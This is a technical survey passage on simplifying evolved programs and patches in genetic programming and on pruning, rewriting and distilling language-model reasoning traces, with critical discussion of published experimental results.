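Suppose a program squares a number by putting the input on the number stack twice and multiplying the two copies. It then tries to reverse a truth value, but the stack of truth values is empty, so this last instruction does nothing. The algorithm deletes it permanently on the first try. If the algorithm instead deletes one copy of the input, the multiplication lacks an argument and the program returns the input itself. On a training case of 3, the output changes from 9 to 3, so the algorithm undoes the deletion. But if the only training inputs were 0 and 1, which equal their own squares, the errors would stay the same. The algorithm would then keep the deletion, and the program would no longer square other numbers.

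Helmuth and colleagues compared five variants of the algorithm. The oldest, called Program, edits the program directly. In 80% of its steps it deletes one or two pieces, each an instruction, a constant or a whole block in parentheses. In the other 20% it removes a pair of parentheses and keeps what was inside.

The other four variants edit the genome, the list of genes that the system translates into a program. They silence genes rather than delete them, so a gene can return later. Restoring a gene while silencing others may help when no single deletion can shorten the program. Two of the variants can also replace an instruction with one that does nothing. This is useful because some programs use the number of waiting instructions as a numerical constant, which stays the same when an instruction is replaced but not when it is removed.

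The table gives each variant's average rank over 24 problems, where 1 is the best of six and 6 the worst.

| Variant | Changes it tries | Rank for small size | Rank for passing unseen cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | deletes pieces or parentheses | 1.87 | 3.67 |
| Genome-Backtracking-Noop | silences, restores or blanks genes | 2.13 | 2.73 |
| Genome-Backtracking | silences or restores genes | 2.79 | 3.02 |
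| Genome-Noop | silences or blanks genes | 3.60 | 3.29 |
| Genome | silences one to four genes | 4.60 | 3.33 |
| No simplification | none | 6.00 | 4.96 |

All five variants reduced most programs to half their size or less, and the differences between them were small by comparison. On unseen cases, every variant did significantly better than no simplification, with no significant differences among the variants.

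### Why simplified programs can do better on unseen cases

The problems came from homework for introductory programming courses. Earlier runs had produced 899 programs that passed every training case for their problem. Helmuth and colleagues count such a program as generalising if it also passes every case in a separate test set, which neither evolution nor simplification used. They simplified each program 100 times with each variant, using 10,000 steps per trial. One trial takes as many program evaluations as ten generations with a population of 1,000, which adds little to a run of several hundred generations.

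Of the 156,404 simplifications that started from a program that failed on unseen cases, 53,787 (34%) produced one that passed them all. Of the 293,000 that started from a program that generalised, only 3,735 (1.3%) broke it. Overall, the share of programs that generalised rose from 65% to 76%. Because 500 simplifications of the same program are not independent, the evidence is weaker than the number of trials suggests, but 899 programs over 24 problems is still a fair sample.

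Exact simplification could not have produced this gain, because it would have preserved a program's wrong answers on unseen cases. Each of the 53,787 repairs and 3,735 failures must therefore have changed the program's output on at least one unseen case. By the strict definition, at least 13% of the simplifications were approximate, even though none changed the errors on the training cases.

Helmuth and colleagues suggest that such changes help more often than they hurt because large programs contain ad hoc parts that fit individual cases without capturing the underlying problem. That can't be the whole explanation, because the algorithm has to keep any part that a training case depends on. It can, however, remove code that makes a difference on other inputs but not on the training cases. Selection never tested what that code does on other inputs, so it is more likely to spoil a right answer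 there than to supply one. Suppose a program that should double its input also subtracts 1 whenever the input exceeds 100, and no training input is that large. Deleting the subtraction leaves every training error at zero and corrects the answer for every input above 100.

Simplification can remove code that a program needs but the training cases don't test. The Double Letters problem was the only one where simplification lowered the share of programs that generalised. Five of its six programs were unaffected. The sixth was simplified 100 times with each variant, and still generalised in only 37 of those attempts with Program and 45 with Genome. It probably contained code for a situation that came up in the test set but not in training.

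Among simplifications of programs that had failed on unseen cases, those that ended with fewer than about 25 pieces were much more likely to generalise than those that stayed large. Helmuth and colleagues call this a correlation, "if not causation". Problem difficulty could produce the same pattern, since easy problems have short solutions that may also be easier to get right. The counts combine all 24 problems, and the five problems with the worst generalisation were among those with the largest simplified programs. The ranks in the table also give little support to the idea that small size itself helps. The Program variant produced the smallest programs but had the worst rank of the five on unseen cases, though not significantly so. Comparing shorter and longer simplifications of the same program would be a better test of whether size itself matters.

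Helmuth and colleagues recommend that users of their system always simplify the final program, but this advice may not apply to every kind of genetic programming. Their system shows no general tendency towards bloat, and much of the removable code in Push programs consists of instructions that lack arguments or act on a stack that does not affect the result. They expect the method to work better for linear genetic programming, where deleting an instruction leaves a working program, than for trees with non-numeric functions. Nearly all deletions in Rockett's trees were exact, so they could do little to improve or harm the results.

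### Minimising evolved patches

*GenProg*, by Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, applies a similar idea to evolved repairs of ordinary software. The system deletes, inserts and swaps statements in a faulty C program until a version passes a set of tests, one of which triggers the bug. This first passing version typically contains at least ten times as many changes as the repair needs. GenProg splits the changes into separate edits and removes unnecessary ones by delta debugging, which tries dropping large groups of edits first and moves on to smaller groups when a test fails. It stops when dropping any single remaining edit would make the program fail a test. The resulting patch may not be the shortest possible, because some edits may be removable only together. The Push algorithm has a weaker guarantee, since it stops after a fixed number of random steps, even if single pieces of code could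 still be removed. Delta debugging removes only evolved changes and leaves the rest of the human-written program as it was. Over 16 programs, the final patches averaged 5.1 lines.

The shortened patch is only as reliable as the tests. When the tests for a web server included no POST requests, which browsers use to submit forms, GenProg produced a repair that disabled such requests. With a test for them, it found a repair that kept them working. The search caused the loss of POST requests in the first repair, but minimising the patch with the same tests could not have detected it. Smith, Barr and colleagues point out in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* that the tests used to create a patch cannot distinguish a correct patch from one that merely fits those tests. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) examine how far the problem persists in repairs by language models in *Is the Cure Still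 Worse Than the Disease?*

Extra tests help only if they exercise the function that the patch damaged. Le Goues and colleagues sent 100,000 randomly generated requests to each of three repaired server programs and found no new failures. But one of the repairs had stopped the interpreter for the web language PHP from replacing single characters in text.

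## Deleting tokens and steps from a chain of thought

Helmuth and colleagues could try 10,000 random deletions on each program because testing a shortened program takes little compute. Testing a shortened trace takes much more, because a large language model has to read it and answer the question again. Most methods therefore score every part of the trace, delete the lowest-scoring parts and test the result afterwards. The score may come from a separate model, from the original model's uncertainty as it generated the trace, or from its attention once it has finished reasoning.

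### Token importance

Xia, Li and colleagues use a small puzzle as an example in *TokenSkip* (2025). Marcus is half Leo's age and five years younger than Deanna, who is 26. How old is Leo? Slightly condensed, the model's trace runs:

1. Deanna is 26.
2. Marcus is five years younger, so he is 26 − 5 = 21.
3. He is half Leo's age, so Leo is twice as old as Marcus.
4. Leo is therefore 2 × 21 = 42.

One way to score a token is by how much it surprises a language model that has read the text before it:

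importance = −log P(token | preceding tokens)

A token with a probability of 0.9 scores 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 scores 4.6. This scoring can undervalue important tokens late in a sentence, because those tokens are usually easy to predict. After "26 − 5 =", a capable model assigns 21 a probability close to 1, so the number that the rest of the solution depends on gets one of the lowest scores.

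TokenSkip instead uses LLMLingua-2, a small model that reads the whole text in both directions and was built to shorten prompts:

importance = P(token is important | whole text)

The scoring model was trained on texts in which GPT-4 had labelled each token as important or not. TokenSkip ranks the tokens by their scores and keeps a chosen share γ of them. The shortened version of the puzzle's trace begins "break down Deanna 26 Marcus five younger 26 - 5 21". Words such as "so" and "since" disappear, but numbers and equations mostly stay, and every step of the argument remains.

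Xia and colleagues then fine-tune the model on its own correct traces, each shortened with a random γ between 0.5 and 1. The prompt includes γ after the question, so a user can later choose how much to shorten the trace. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 86.2% with 213 tokens per trace before this training. Afterwards, it scored 86.1% with 198 tokens at γ = 0.9, 82.5% with 150 at γ = 0.7, and 78.2% with 113 at γ = 0.5. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct lost less than 0.4 points when its traces shrank from 313 tokens to 181.

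Cutting Llama's output off at half length left an accuracy of 7%, but that is a weak comparison because the cut usually comes before the answer. In a more informative comparison, LLMLingua-2 gave better results than the surprise score, and letting GPT-4o choose the tokens worked better still. That comparison did not include random deletion, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain without a score.

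### Step entropy

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, delete whole steps, which they define as the blocks of text between blank lines. Their score is the model's uncertainty while it wrote the step. Before each token, the model assigns a probability p to every token it might write next, and the entropy of this distribution is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A token's entropy is 0 bits if the model is certain of it and 1 bit if the model is split evenly between two tokens. A step's entropy is the sum over its tokens, and the steps with the lowest entropy are deleted first. The idea is that a step adds little if the model could hardly have written it differently.

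Suppose the model's uncertainty in the puzzle was as follows (the figures are invented):

| Step | Tokens | Mean entropy per token | Step entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Deanna is 26 | 6 | 0.30 | 1.8 |
| 2. Marcus is 21 | 18 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| 3. Leo is twice as old | 16 | 0.40 | 6.4 |
| 4. Leo is 42 | 12 | 0.10 | 1.2 |

Pruning half of the steps removes steps 4 and 1, and the model can still answer by doubling 21. Because a sum favours long steps, Li and colleagues also define a version that divides by the number of tokens. That version would remove steps 4 and 2, so the model would also have to do the subtraction. They recommend this version, although their description of the pruning procedure refers to the sum.

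They also prove that a step's entropy limits how much information it can add about the answer if all the other steps are known. For a set of deleted steps, the limit is the sum of their entropies. This guarantee is weak when most of a trace is deleted. For example, 200 steps with half a bit of entropy each give a limit of 100 bits, but an integer answer between 0 and 999 contains at most 10 bits.

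A more basic problem is that predictable steps can still be necessary. A model writing out a long multiplication may give each digit a probability near 1, so the entropy is close to zero, but it may get the product wrong if it answers without the intermediate lines.

### Testing step entropy against random deletion

For their main experiment, Li and colleagues took 50 maths problems and had DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small reasoning model, write a full trace for each. They replaced between 10% and 100% of the steps with a SKIP marker, closed the reasoning and asked the model for the final answer only. They chose the steps in three ways:

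- With the lowest-entropy steps first, accuracy held until 80% of the steps were gone.
- With steps in random order, it began to fall at 40%.
- With the highest-entropy steps first, it fell immediately. Beyond 40%, it was lower than with no reasoning at all.

The three methods removed different amounts of text, so this comparison supports the score less strongly than it appears to. Low-entropy steps tend to be short. On harder benchmarks, the lowest-entropy 80% of this model's steps made up only 30% to 37% of the tokens. Random pruning removes about that much text after removing 40% of the steps, which is where its accuracy began to fall. Low-entropy and random pruning may therefore have begun to lose accuracy after removing about the same amount of text. High-entropy pruning removes most of the text after removing only a fifth of the steps.

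*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares selection methods that keep equal amounts of text, using six models and tasks that include maths, logic puzzles and science questions. On both AIME 2025, a difficult maths competition, and a set of logic puzzles, keeping the most uncertain sentences gave lower accuracy than keeping random ones for all six models, although some of the differences were tiny. Keeping the most predictable sentences was no better overall. The experiment scored sentences rather than blocks and left no markers, so it is not an exact repeat, but it removes most of the reason to think that entropy identifies dispensable steps. Researchers also disagree about whether high or low entropy marks the less important text, and *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) treats uncertain units as less important.

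In the same comparison, keeping predictable single tokens had an advantage only in maths. The explanation was that digits are easy to predict and also carry much of the content, and the advantage disappeared without them. This fits TokenSkip's tendency to keep numbers and equations.

Random deletion probably works as well as it does because long traces are repetitive. If a result appears both before and after it is checked, a random half of the sentences will often include it at least once.

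Even if entropy is a poor guide, pruning traces reduces accuracy surprisingly little. With 80% of the steps removed, DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy fell from 63.7% to 62.2% on a set of 40,000 problems and from 48.4% to 47.3% on another of 90,000. The results on AIME are less reliable, because each year's competition has only 30 problems. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 appeared to rise from 79.31% to 81.48%, but those percentages correspond to 23 of 29 and 22 of 27, so the number of right answers may have fallen.

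Easy problems also make pruning look safer than it is. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, scored 94.1% on GSM8K with its full traces and 93.9% with no reasoning, so pruning could not have lowered its score much, whichever steps were removed. On AIME 2024, it scored 79% with full traces, 74% with 80% of the steps pruned, and 62% with no reasoning.

Li and colleagues also tested what to put in place of a deleted step, again with DeepSeek-R1-7B and the 50 problems:

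| Replacement | 80% of steps pruned | 90% of steps pruned |
|---|---|---|
| SKIP marker | 74% | 70% |
| the words "and then" | 74% | 70% |
| MASK marker | 74% | 68% |
| nothing | 74% | 68% |

They conclude that signaling the omission is critical. But with 50 problems, the difference between 70% and 68% is one answer, which is no basis for choosing among the four.

### Attention from the end-of-thinking marker

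Reasoning models write a special marker when they finish their reasoning and begin the answer. Lan, Dai and Li (2026), in *CRISP*, use this marker to score the steps before it. Whenever a language model processes a token, it draws on the earlier tokens in different proportions, called attention weights. The model has many layers, each with several attention heads, and every head has its own set of weights. CRISP's score for a step is

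S = (1 / number of tokens in the step) × Σ attention from the marker to each token

where the sum runs over all tokens, layers and heads. Lan and colleagues chose the marker because, in the deeper layers, the model attends mainly to the marker while it writes the answer and much less to the reasoning itself. The marker seems to collect what the answer needs.

They tested the score by deleting steps and measuring perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the final answer a lower probability. Perplexity rose sharply when they deleted the steps with the most attention, slowly when they deleted those with the least, and at a rate in between when they deleted steps at random. This supports the score, though perplexity can change without changing the answer.

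CRISP goes through the trace from beginning to end and chooses among four operations. The score limits the choice:

| Condition | Allowed operations |
|---|---|
| the step closely resembles the last one in the shortened trace | fuse the two |
| attention in the lowest 20% | prune or rewrite |
| attention in the middle | rewrite |
| attention in the highest 30% | keep or rewrite |

A language model does the fusing and rewriting. Where there is a choice, CRISP takes the operation with the highest reward:

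reward = log P(answer | question, shortened trace with the edited step) − log P(answer | question, shortened trace so far) − 0.005 × length of the edited step

Suppose a high-attention step has 40 tokens and keeping it raises the log-probability of the right answer by 0.30. The length penalty is 0.20, so the reward for keeping the step is 0.10. If a 12-token rewrite raises the log-probability by 0.25, its reward is 0.25 − 0.06 = 0.19, so CRISP rewrites the step. Pruning always has a reward of 0, because it changes nothing and adds no tokens. In practice, CRISP rewrote 57% of steps, fused 18%, kept 3% and pruned the rest.

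An example in the paper asks for the difference between the sum and the product of 1/2 and 1/3. The original trace finds the sum, 5/6, and the product, 1/6, subtracts to get 4/6, and simplifies this to 2/3. It then repeats the whole calculation as a check. CRISP prunes the first subtraction and simplification. This does no harm because the check includes both steps, and CRISP keeps them there in rewritten form.

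The search often leaves a disjointed trace, so before training, a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrites it as fluent reasoning, using the question and the original trace. Much of CRISP's success depends on this last stage. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (which Li and colleagues call DeepSeek-R1-7B) scored 87.4% with 3,053 tokens per trace. After training on the rewritten traces, it scored 84.2% with 1,146 tokens. Without the rewriting stage, it scored only 70.6% with 1,588 tokens. The overall result is therefore not good evidence for the attention score, because DeepSeek-V3 could have used the original trace to restore anything the search had wrongly removed.

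Lan and colleagues also trained the same model with TokenSkip at γ = 0.7, and it scored 79.2% with 2,636 tokens. On a smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model, TokenSkip reduced accuracy from 78.2% to 66.8% and made the traces slightly longer. TokenSkip's good results on traces of a few hundred tokens may not carry over to the long traces that reasoning models generate.

### Reading a pruned trace and rerunning a pruned program

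Rerunning a shortened program recomputes every intermediate value from the input, so if the output is still right, the program did not need the deleted code for that input. A shortened trace, however, still contains results that the model reached with the help of the deleted steps. Suppose a method deletes step 2 from the puzzle's trace, where the model works out that Marcus is 21. Step 4 still reads "2 × 21 = 42", so the model can copy the answer. The equivalent edit to a program would replace the code that computes Marcus's age with the number 21. That program would be right for this question but wrong if Deanna were 27.

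A successful pruning test shows that the remaining text is enough for the model to find the answer, but not that the model could have written that text without the deleted steps.

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, address part of this problem by testing for two properties. A pruned trace is sufficient if the model gives the right answer in at least four of five attempts after reading it. The sentence "The answer is 42" would pass that test on its own. So the trace must also be attainable, meaning that the model might plausibly have written it:

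attainability = 1 − (perplexity of pruned trace − perplexity of full trace) / (perplexity of bare answer − perplexity of full trace)

If the full trace has a perplexity of 2, the bare answer has 12 and the pruned trace has 4, attainability is 1 − (4 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 0.8, which just meets the threshold.

One study tested five models on maths problems that they could solve with reasoning but usually not without it. Before pruning, the researchers removed every step that stated the answer or was enough on its own to produce it, and everything after the point where the model could already answer. They then removed steps one at a time, undoing any removal that made the trace fail either test. On average, 18% to 31% of the steps remained. Much of the reasoning can therefore be removed even when the model can't copy the answer.

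The order of removal mattered little. Trying to remove the steps in random order left 22% to 33%, only slightly more than ordering them by gradients inside the model. Ranking them with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had only the text, left 31% to 43%. Testing each removal separately seems to matter more than having a good score to rank the steps by, as with the random deletions in Push programs.

Attainability still doesn't prove that the model would write the pruned trace. Perplexity averages over all tokens, so one implausible leap in a long trace barely changes it. And the intermediate results in the remaining steps come from a run in which the model had also written the deleted text.

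The deleted steps also affect the remaining tokens' activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes each token. In a normal pruning test, the model reads the shortened trace and computes new activations. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection* compares this with a test that restores the activations the remaining tokens had in the full trace. With new activations, the models needed a random 73% of the tokens to reach 90% of their original accuracy on AIME 2025. With the original activations, they needed 32%. Both tests selected tokens at random, so the difference must come from information about the deleted text in the original activations. A model that reads only the shortened trace, or is trained on it, doesn't have this information.

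### Letting the model continue

Deleting a step and having the model regenerate everything after it is closer to rerunning a program. It also tests early steps better than cutting the trace short and forcing an answer, as *Thought Anchors* (2025) explains. If the solution depends on a step near the end, an answer forced before that step will be wrong whether or not the early steps were useful.

But the model may write the deleted step again in its new continuation. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore keep resampling until nothing similar appears anywhere later in the trace, and count how many attempts this takes. Steps that the model quickly writes again may look unimportant in a single test even though the answer depends on them. The method takes a lot of computation. Macar and colleagues generated 100 continuations for each sentence because a model's output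 varies between attempts, whereas most evolved programs give the same output every time.

Resampling can also be misleading. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a model evaluating a long logical expression. A strong model may reach the right answer from every point in the trace, so no step changes its chance of success. By that measure none of the steps matters, even though the model may be unable to answer without working through the expression.

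In *Think Clearly*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) delete tokens while the model is still reasoning. Every 100 to 300 tokens, they insert an instruction to stop and summarise, followed by the end-of-thinking marker. They measure the attention from this marker to the earlier tokens and remove the least-attended ones from the model's working memory. They then delete the inserted message and let the model continue without direct access to the removed tokens.

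A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 36.7% to 46.7% on AIME 2024 and from 23.3% to 36.7% on AIME 2025. Each test has 30 problems, so the gains are three and four extra correct answers. Removing random tokens gained three answers on AIME 2025 but none on AIME 2024. The experiment suggests that a model can continue well without some of its earlier text, and may even benefit from losing it. But the activations kept in memory for the remaining tokens were computed when the removed tokens were still there, so the removed text can still influence what follows.

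A model trained on pruned traces doesn't have this help, because it has to write the short version from the first word. Li and colleagues compared the two cases on MATH-500. DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 88.2% with its full traces, and the same when it read versions with 80% of the steps pruned. After fine-tuning on traces pruned in the same way, it wrote 25% fewer tokens and scored 85.9%. Fine-tuning itself may account for some of that loss, but the loss did not show up in the test on finished traces.

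## Rewriting reasoning and training a model on the shorter version

Deleting tokens or steps from a trace leaves gaps, no matter which score is used to choose what to delete. A language model can close these gaps by rewriting the trace. It can merge two calculations into one sentence or drop a false start together with the remark that corrects it, and the result reads like an ordinary short solution.

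Most methods follow the same procedure. A teacher model attempts a large set of problems, and an automatic check discards the traces that end in a wrong answer. Researchers instruct a second model, the compressor, to shorten each remaining trace while keeping the essential steps. They then fine-tune a student model on the short traces and measure how much it writes and how often it is right on new questions.

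### Keeping the long traces in the training data

*C3oT* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to compress the human-written solutions in existing data sets. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The original solution works out 48/2 = 24 and then 48 + 24 = 72. The compressed solution gives only the results, 24 and 72.

They then fine-tuned Llama 2 models on both versions. Each question appears twice in the training data, once with a request for a detailed thought process and the long solution, and once with a request for the briefest possible thought process and the short solution. On new questions, the model always gets the second request. The hope is that it learns to reason from the long solutions and can still use that ability when it writes a short one. The 7-billion-parameter model had these results on GSM8K, the set of school maths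 problems:

| Training data | Accuracy | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|
| long solutions only | 37.4% | none |
| short solutions only | 31.0% | 59% |
| both, with no request to tell them apart | 34.5% | 36% |
| both, each with its own request | 36.9% | 57% |

Training on short solutions alone lowered the score by six points, and adding the long ones recovered nearly all of that. On two sets of common-sense questions, training on both beat training on long solutions alone, by 5.4 and 2.8 points. Some of the improvement may come from more training. With two versions of every question, the model saw twice as many examples in the same number of passes, and Kang and colleagues did not give the other models extra passes to match.

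A refined version chose the degree of compression separately for each question. GPT-4 compressed the solutions to six different degrees, from half the original length down to nothing. Starting with the most compressed set, Kang and colleagues trained models on four fifths of the questions and tested them on the remaining fifth. If at least one of three attempts at a question was right, the question entered the final training data at that degree of compression. Otherwise, they tried the next milder degree. The model trained on this selection scored 40.9%, higher than the model trained on the long solutions, and its solutions were 71% shorter than the originals. One correct answer in three attempts could be luck, but the result suggests that the best degree of compression varies by question.

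### Asking for fewer steps

C3oT uses an outside model to shorten the reasoning. In *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead had the model produce its own shorter solutions. They first trained it on complete solutions, with an instruction such as "Solve it in 4 steps" after each question. Then they asked it to solve the same questions in one or two fewer steps. They added the answers that were correct and short enough to the complete solutions, and trained a new model on the mixture. They did this five times.

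Nobody knows in advance how many steps a new question needs, so after each round they also trained a separate model on the same mixture without the step numbers. The results below come from these separate models.

The experiments used three artificial tasks with clearly defined steps:

- In the algebra task, the model isolates an unknown in an equation written in unfamiliar symbols. The training equations had up to seven variables and took up to five steps.
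- In the addition task, it adds numbers of up to three digits, one digit at a time.
- In the direction task, it follows up to ten turns and gives the final direction.

At first, only 8% of the algebra solutions with one step fewer were right, and only 3% of those with two steps fewer. Those few correct answers were enough to start the process, and eventually more than 90% were right. On the other two tasks, the models at first rarely used fewer steps when asked, so Liu and colleagues supplied some shortened examples, for instance by removing a left turn and the right turn directly after it.

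The table compares Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) after training on complete solutions only and after the fifth round. The "longer" and "longest" problems are longer than any in the training data. In the direction task, "longer" problems have 11 to 20 turns and "longest" problems have 21 to 30.

| Task | Steps, familiar lengths | Accuracy, familiar lengths | Accuracy, longer | Accuracy, longest |
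|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 3.2 → 2.4 | 99.9% → 99.8% | 85.9% → 90.7% | 7.9% → 8.1% |
| Addition | 2.9 → 1.5 | 100% → 99.2% | 0.1% → 14.0% | 0% → 4.8% |
| Directions | 7.0 → 6.5 | 100% → 100% | 90.0% → 89.3% | 42.0% → 51.8% |

A smaller model, phi-3-mini, also improved on the longest problems in all three tasks. These figures are averages over three runs, which sometimes differed widely. On the longest direction problems, phi-3-mini rose from 62.7% before the rounds began to 73.9%, but the starting figure has a standard deviation of 18 points, so the rise may be due to chance.

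Llama 2's gain in addition is too large for that. After training on complete solutions, the model wrote about three steps, as in its training examples, even for numbers of four to seven digits. After the five rounds, it often added several digits in a single step, which probably let it get through a longer number before it stopped.

As in C3oT, training still required the long solutions. When Liu and colleagues trained phi-3-mini on only the shortened algebra solutions, its accuracy was lower at every problem length, for example 93.7% instead of 99.0% on the longer problems.

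The method shortened solutions only slightly on GSM8K. Over five rounds, the average solution to problems of familiar length fell from 4.23 steps to 4.08, and accuracy fell from 79.9% to 78.4%. Liu and colleagues found that the model often made errors in the intermediate steps when it tried to skip some. In the artificial tasks, a merged step combines several operations of the same kind, so one shortcut works on thousands of problems. GSM8K consists of word problems whose steps differ from one to the next, which may leave fewer shortcuts to learn.

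### Compressing the traces of large reasoning models

The solutions in these experiments had only a few steps. Reasoning models write far more, and much of it is repetition and checking, so compression might do less harm. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) tested this on a large scale in *Compress-Distill*. Two teacher models, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B, each solved just over 280,000 questions, mostly multiple-choice questions on medicine and maths. Qwen's traces averaged about 7,100 characters and gpt-oss's about 3,800. Two other models then each rewrote every trace to make it shorter. Llama-3.3-70B reduced the averages to 1,008 characters for Qwen and 793 for gpt-oss, and Ministral-3-14B reduced them to 613 and 554.

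Griot and colleagues fine-tuned four students, each for one pass through the data. The table gives the results with Qwen as the teacher. Each cell lists the result of training on full traces, then on traces compressed by Llama, then on traces compressed by Ministral.

| Student | Accuracy (%) | Median reasoning length (characters) | Training cost (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53.2 / 48.1 / 50.0 | 8,791 / 1,080 / 733 | 4.2 / 0.7 / 0.6 |
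| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 / 66.5 / 65.2 | 7,783 / 1,051 / 714 | 24.4 / 3.4 / 2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.6 / 83.4 / 81.7 | 4,180 / 1,004 / 685 | 26.7 / 4.1 / 3.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.5 / 76.9 / 75.4 | 6,539 / 1,046 / 742 | 25.0 / 4.9 / 4.0 |

Full traces gave the highest accuracy in all 14 combinations of teacher, student and training method. With the better of the two compressors, accuracy was about 2 to 8 points lower. Students trained on compressed traces wrote much less, and their median length was close to that of the traces, whatever the size of the student. However, after full training on Llama's compressed traces, the smallest student failed to stop before the 8,192-token limit on 23% of the questions.

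The training figures exclude the compression itself, which took about 67 GPU-hours with Llama and 9 with Ministral. Training Qwen3.5-9B on the traces Llama compressed saved 23 GPU-hours, so Llama's compression saves compute overall only if several students train on the same traces or if a student's shorter answers save enough once it is in use. Ministral's compression used less compute than it saved in training that one student.

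Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well the students reason, because they can answer many multiple-choice questions from memory. In a variant that trained only a small set of added parameters, Qwen3.5-9B scored 78.1% overall after training on answers without reasoning, and 86.2% after training on full traces. On the maths questions, the scores were 31.9% and 94.3%.

As a control, Griot and colleagues cut off each of Qwen's full traces at the length of Ministral's version, to test whether rewriting works better than stopping early. For the fully trained Qwen3.5-9B, cutting scored slightly higher overall, at 83.0% against 81.7%. But on maths, the student trained on cut traces scored 61.5% and the one trained on rewritten traces scored 89.5%, evidently because rewriting keeps calculations that a cut removes.

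Compression raised the maths score of one student model, Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 67.1% after full training on Qwen's full traces, and 70.2% and 68.1% after training on the compressed ones. After training on the full traces, it reached the token limit on 6% of all questions, often during long calculations, so the advantage of compression might disappear with a higher limit.

Griot and colleagues conclude that most of the general loss of accuracy comes from removing deliberation that the students would otherwise have learned to imitate, rather than from students learning the compressors' mistakes. They had gpt-oss-120B compare Qwen's traces with their compressed versions, and it rated 98% as faithful. Their conclusion seems right, although on GSM8K the same judge found that only about 86% of the compressed traces supported the right answer by themselves. Training for a single pass may also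 contribute to the loss. Students with compressed traces trained on only 12% to 30% as many tokens, so they could have made several passes through their data with the same compute. Griot and colleagues did not test whether that would narrow the gap.

### A model as its own teacher

A further weakness of fine-tuning on another model's traces is that, during training, the student predicts each token from text the other model wrote. Afterwards it has to continue from its own text, which may contain detours and mistakes that never appeared in the training data. The less the training text resembles what the student would write itself, the sooner it reaches situations it was not trained on.

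Self-distillation reduces this mismatch by using the same model as teacher and student. Only the teacher's prompt includes a request for brevity. In *Better Starts, Better Ends*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in two stages.

In the first stage, the model solves each training problem once after being asked to be concise. Dong and colleagues keep the correct solutions and fine-tune the model to write them without that request. The model could already write every training trace, and it learns to be concise by default.

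In the second stage, the student writes a trace for the plain problem. A copy of the model then reads the same problem with the request for brevity, followed by the student's trace. At each position in the trace, the copy gives its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The quantity to minimise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the positions:

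KL(q‖p) = Σ q log(q / p)

Here q is the student's probability for a token, p is the copy's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose the student has just found that Marcus is 21. The student gives "Wait" a probability of 0.6 and "So" 0.4, while the copy, which has been asked to be brief, gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.6 × log 3 + 0.4 × log 0.5 ≈ 0.38. Training lowers the divergence by making "Wait" less likely at this point.

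The student wrote everything up to that point, so it trains on the situations it gets into. The copy doesn't write its own solution, and this stage doesn't check answers. This stage is limited because the copy can only guide the choice of the next token. If the student is already deep in an unnecessary detour, the copy has to continue from there. Dong and colleagues added the first stage so that the student would start with more direct traces.

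On MATH-500, the set of competition problems, Qwen3-8B had these results:

| Version | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| original | 86.2% | 3,099 |
| original, with the request for brevity | 89.2% | 2,045 |
| first stage only | 88.2% | 2,057 |
| second stage only | 89.6% | 2,102 |
| both stages | 92.0% | 1,115 |

Each stage alone has about the same effect as asking the model to be brief. Together they halve the length again. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the second stage starting from more direct traces. But the first stage also changes the teacher, which is then a copy of an already concise model, and asking it to be brief probably makes it briefer still. The experiments don't separate these two effects.

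Reversing the order of the stages gave shorter traces with the smaller Qwen3-4B, but lowered its accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition from 40.8% to 28.3%. Dong and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on fixed traces at the end overwrites some of what the model learned from its own traces.

The shorter traces probably improved accuracy mainly by finishing within the token limit. Dong and colleagues stopped every trace at 8,192 tokens, and a trace that stops there usually has no answer. Qwen3-8B rose from 38.3% to 58.3% on AIME 2024 under this limit, but Li and colleagues measured 79% for the same model in their study of step entropy. The lengths in the table leave out traces that hit the limit, so the original model's true average is higher than 3,099.

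*Contrastive On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also suggests that a model doesn't need a stronger teacher to become concise. It reports that a frozen copy of the student was a good enough teacher at four model sizes.

### Answering before the reasoning is complete

Self-distillation can also shorten a model's reasoning without short traces to imitate. In *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (Silvestri and Cetin, 2026), a frozen copy of the model writes a full trace and an answer. The student reads only the beginning of that trace, cut off at a random point, and learns to give the same answer with the same confidence. In the puzzle about Leo's age, the student might see only that Deanna is 26 and Marcus is 21, and have to answer 42.

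Training on GSM8K questions made Qwen3-4B much better at answering early. When Silvestri and Cetin stopped its reasoning after 128 tokens, it scored 63.5%, up from 26.3%. With up to 8,192 tokens, its score fell from 94.5% to 93.6%. The model also began to stop sooner by itself, and the average trace that led to a correct answer shrank from 783 tokens to 247, although the training adjusted only the answers and never rewarded brevity.

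In one example, Ray has 25 lollipops, keeps 5 and shares the rest among four friends. The original model finds the answer, rechecks both calculations and writes out a question about whether it has missed anything. The trained model does each calculation once, apart from a brief restatement.

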